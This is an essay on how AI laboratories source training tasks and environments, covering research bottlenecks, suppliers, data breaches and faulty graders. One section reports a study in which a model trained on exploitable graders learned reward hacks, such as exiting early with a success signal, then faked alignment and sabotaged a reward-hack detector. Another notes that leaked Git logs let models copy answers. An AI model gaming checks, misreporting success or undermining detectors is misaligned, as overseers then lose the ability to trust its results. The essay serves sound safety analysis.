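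### Whether writing tasks will slow AI-run research

AI companies increasingly use models to develop the next models. If people had to write the training tasks, that work might hold back everything else. Thomas Kwa of METR makes the general point about programming: if half of a research project is something other than coding and can't go faster, then no speed-up in coding will more than double the output. Others at METR disagree with how he applies it. For tasks, the same reasoning gives

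overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *k*)

where *h* is the share of research time spent waiting for human-written tasks and *k* is how much faster everything else becomes. If *h* is 10% and the rest doubles in speed, research goes 1.8 times as fast. If the rest becomes 20 times as fast, research goes only 6.9 times as fast, and it can never exceed 10. The delay hardly matters at first but becomes a serious limit later.

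Anthropic's figures suggest that the early stage is more relevant now. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people supervised the R&D work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

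It is unclear how much faster research staff would have to work to double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic estimated that the speed-up would have to be about ten times what it had observed. An essay on Redwood Research's blog, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, interprets this as a roughly 40-fold increase in the speed of labor, and argues that about fivefold would be enough. If the essay is right, a shortage of tasks could become an obstacle fairly soon.

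A laboratory can shorten the wait for tasks, though, by hiring more writers or by building a stock of tasks before it needs them. It can hire 1,000 lawyers at once to write 1,000 tasks, whereas hiring more people can't shorten an experiment that takes a month. It is harder to hire more people to check the work, because few know how, and suppliers say they lack such people.

Tasks are also relatively easy to generate in AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost always fifteen months later. The published results serve as an answer key, so any reproducible paper could be used to generate tasks. Patel, too, observes that a laboratory doesn't need to teach a model to make consultants' slides in order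 to automate AI research. He takes the purchase of slide-making tasks as a sign that laboratories don't expect their models to learn well on the job. A simpler explanation is that laboratories buy these tasks because consultants are among their customers.

Choosing what to research is harder to grade. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Such tasks require people who have done the research, but frontier laboratories already employ them, and records of finished projects show what they tried and how it turned out.

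Models can also build environments, and Greenblatt estimated in 2025 when they would do it well without much help. He guessed that engineers take a few days to build a new class of good environments. A model would then need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, which he expected in about three years. He expected no sudden change then, because models would already be helping people build environments.

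Progress since then suggests an earlier date. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests can measure. METR usually reports the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, and the length at 80% reliability is shorter. If it is a fifth as long, about 3 hours, it must double almost three times to reach 24 hours. The Next Web puts the doubling time at roughly four months, so this would happen about a year after METR's measurement, in 2027 instead of 2028.

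Agent World Model and Microsoft's copies of websites show that models can build useful environments before reaching this level, though both had bugs. A laboratory can therefore already automate most of the work of building environments, but people still have to spend time checking them.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, places the generation of environments fourth among seven milestones on the way to recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to improve. It warns that a system may keep producing better agents without getting any better at producing them, and that unreliable feedback can steer it away from its purpose. For example, a model trained with flawed graders written by an earlier model may write even worse ones. People may still be needed to prevent this after models can write the tasks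 without them.

### User data, partners and shared suppliers

A laboratory with its own popular product has a source of tasks that its rivals can't buy. According to Patel, Cursor's text-completion model learns from more than 400 million requests a day by predicting which suggested edits programmers accept. This works because every user supplies the same kind of feedback, whereas a consultant who asks an agent for a market analysis may never say whether it was any good.

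Developers without enough users of their own try to buy the data. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), another Huxiu article, describes the founder of a profitable AI application who asked an acquaintance at DeepSeek about technical trends. The acquaintance suggested giving up the product and selling the data instead, and the prices tempted the founder. Users of such a product may not know that their work is for sale. A laboratory that trains on their work takes a legal and ethical risk that it wouldn't take with commissioned tasks.

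A software company such as Stripe can partner with a laboratory and let agents practice in a test version of its product, so the laboratory doesn't have to evade bot detection or build a copy. The company also knows which mistakes its customers make. In return, it may get agents that use its product better than they use a competitor's, so the laboratory should check that the tasks don't simply train its model to recommend the partner.

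Most laboratories also share suppliers. According to 茄子, Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the newer developers Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Suppliers serve foreign competitors too. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, although this covers much more than environments. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that American policymakers can use existing law to stop such sales.

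A supplier with several customers learns what each of them wants to improve, and an employee who leaves can take that information with them. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) describes a lawsuit in which Scale AI accused a former executive of copying over 100 confidential files, including some about its plans for a major customer, and giving them to Mercor, his new employer.

Information can also leak through a security breach. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a free program that developers use to connect their software to AI services. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP had inserted code to steal passwords and other credentials. LiteLLM's maintainers removed the code within hours, but programmers typically download the program millions of times a day. Mercor confirmed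 that it was one of thousands of companies affected.

Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It wasn't clear how the group had obtained the samples. The Next Web (2026) reported that the breach might have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people and, of more concern to laboratories, their methods for selecting data and training models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that contractors had filed at least seven class actions by late April.

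A rival that gets hold of a laboratory's training tasks saves the cost of buying them. If tests leak, the answers may end up in a model's training text, and the laboratory can no longer trust the scores. This is a reason to write the most important tests in-house, even if a supplier could do it more cheaply.

Laboratories can also tell suppliers less, but then contractors such as Katya have to write tasks without knowing their purpose. Telling in-house staff the purpose doesn't create the same risk.

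Laboratories that buy tasks from the same supplier also share its mistakes. If a supplier sells a task with a faulty grader to five laboratories, five models may learn the same flawed behavior. A customer that switches models to avoid that behavior may find it in the new model too.

### What a faulty grader can teach

A false pass can teach a model more than how to cheat on one task. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They first trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to those tricks. One trick is to make the program exit with a success signal before any test can fail.

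The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, in 12% of attempts it tried to make the detector less effective.

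Ordinary safety training on chatbot conversations only partly helped, because the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

The researchers also tried adding a line to the training prompt that said cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. They suggest that a model normally associates cheating with being a bad actor in general, and that permission breaks the association. Anthropic calls this technique inoculation prompting. It means that the wording of a prompt can change what a model learns from a loophole the task writer missed.

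The study shows that this kind of harm is possible, but not how often it happens. The researchers had taught the model about the tricks beforehand and chosen environments where the tricks worked. In an ordinary run, a model has to find the loopholes itself, and a developer will have closed some of them. But a large run gives the model many chances to find one. If 1% of the prompts in a training step like Xiaomi's had an exploitable grader, the model would encounter about 16 such prompts in every step.

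Some sets contain far more than 1%. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, report that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released from its MiMo-V2.6 work leaked information through Git logs, which record changes to a program. A model could look there for the original repair. Xiaomi had said it deleted later versions of the code and searched for loopholes, and CMLKevin and Sun don't say whether the leaks were present during training. Either way, anyone who now trains on the released environments without fixing them may teach a model to look for the answer instead of solving the problem.

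They say, based on conversations with employees, that Chinese laboratories usually assign too few people to such checks, because managers want senior researchers to improve capabilities and don't want to slow development. They estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. They propose to place their own auditors inside the laboratories and are seeking donations and investment, so they benefit if the problem looks serious. Still, their proposal is cheap compared with the training it would protect.

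Human-written tasks carry these risks too. People wrote the SWE-bench Verified tests that turned out to reject correct solutions, and Git logs can reveal the solution in human-made repositories as easily as in generated ones. A laboratory should therefore run the same search for loopholes on every grader before training a model on it.

### What people should keep writing

People should keep making some judgments even if a model could write them equally well, because those judgments determine what a developer permits. For example, an agent that manages someone's accounts needs a rule for when to ask before making a payment. Experts may discover better ways to negotiate a contract, but an agent would still need the customer's permission to sign it. Silver and Sutton's argument that human opinions limit what a model can learn applies much less to such rules.

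Generated rubrics fell furthest behind human ones on RubricBench's safety questions, which is a reason for caution. Newer models may well do better, but a developer should still decide which requests its model refuses and write enough examples to make that decision clear.

People should also decide how much credit a model gets for admitting failure. If a grader gives zero both to an honest report of an unfinished job and to a false claim of success, training doesn't favor the honest report. If the grader accepts some false claims, they earn more on average than honest reports. A task's author can correct this by giving honest reports partial credit, but too little has no effect and too much teaches the model to give up early.

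The case for independent authors is strongest for the tests that decide whether a model is safe to release. Suppose a model-written training grader misses a certain kind of misconduct 10% of the time, and a human-written test also misses it 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If the same model writes both, they may miss the same cases, and the rate at which both miss it can be as high as 10%.

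Paying people to write 5,000 tasks about permission, honesty and refusal would cost $10 million at $2,000 each, only 1% of the environment budget that Anthropic reportedly discussed. Models could help by drafting variations, finding contradictions between rules and trying to exploit the graders. A person would then have to read the contradictions and decide which rule should prevail, and people's time is harder to buy than computing. Two task writers may also decide differently, so a laboratory needs someone with the authority to settle the disagreement, and it needs a record of the reasons.
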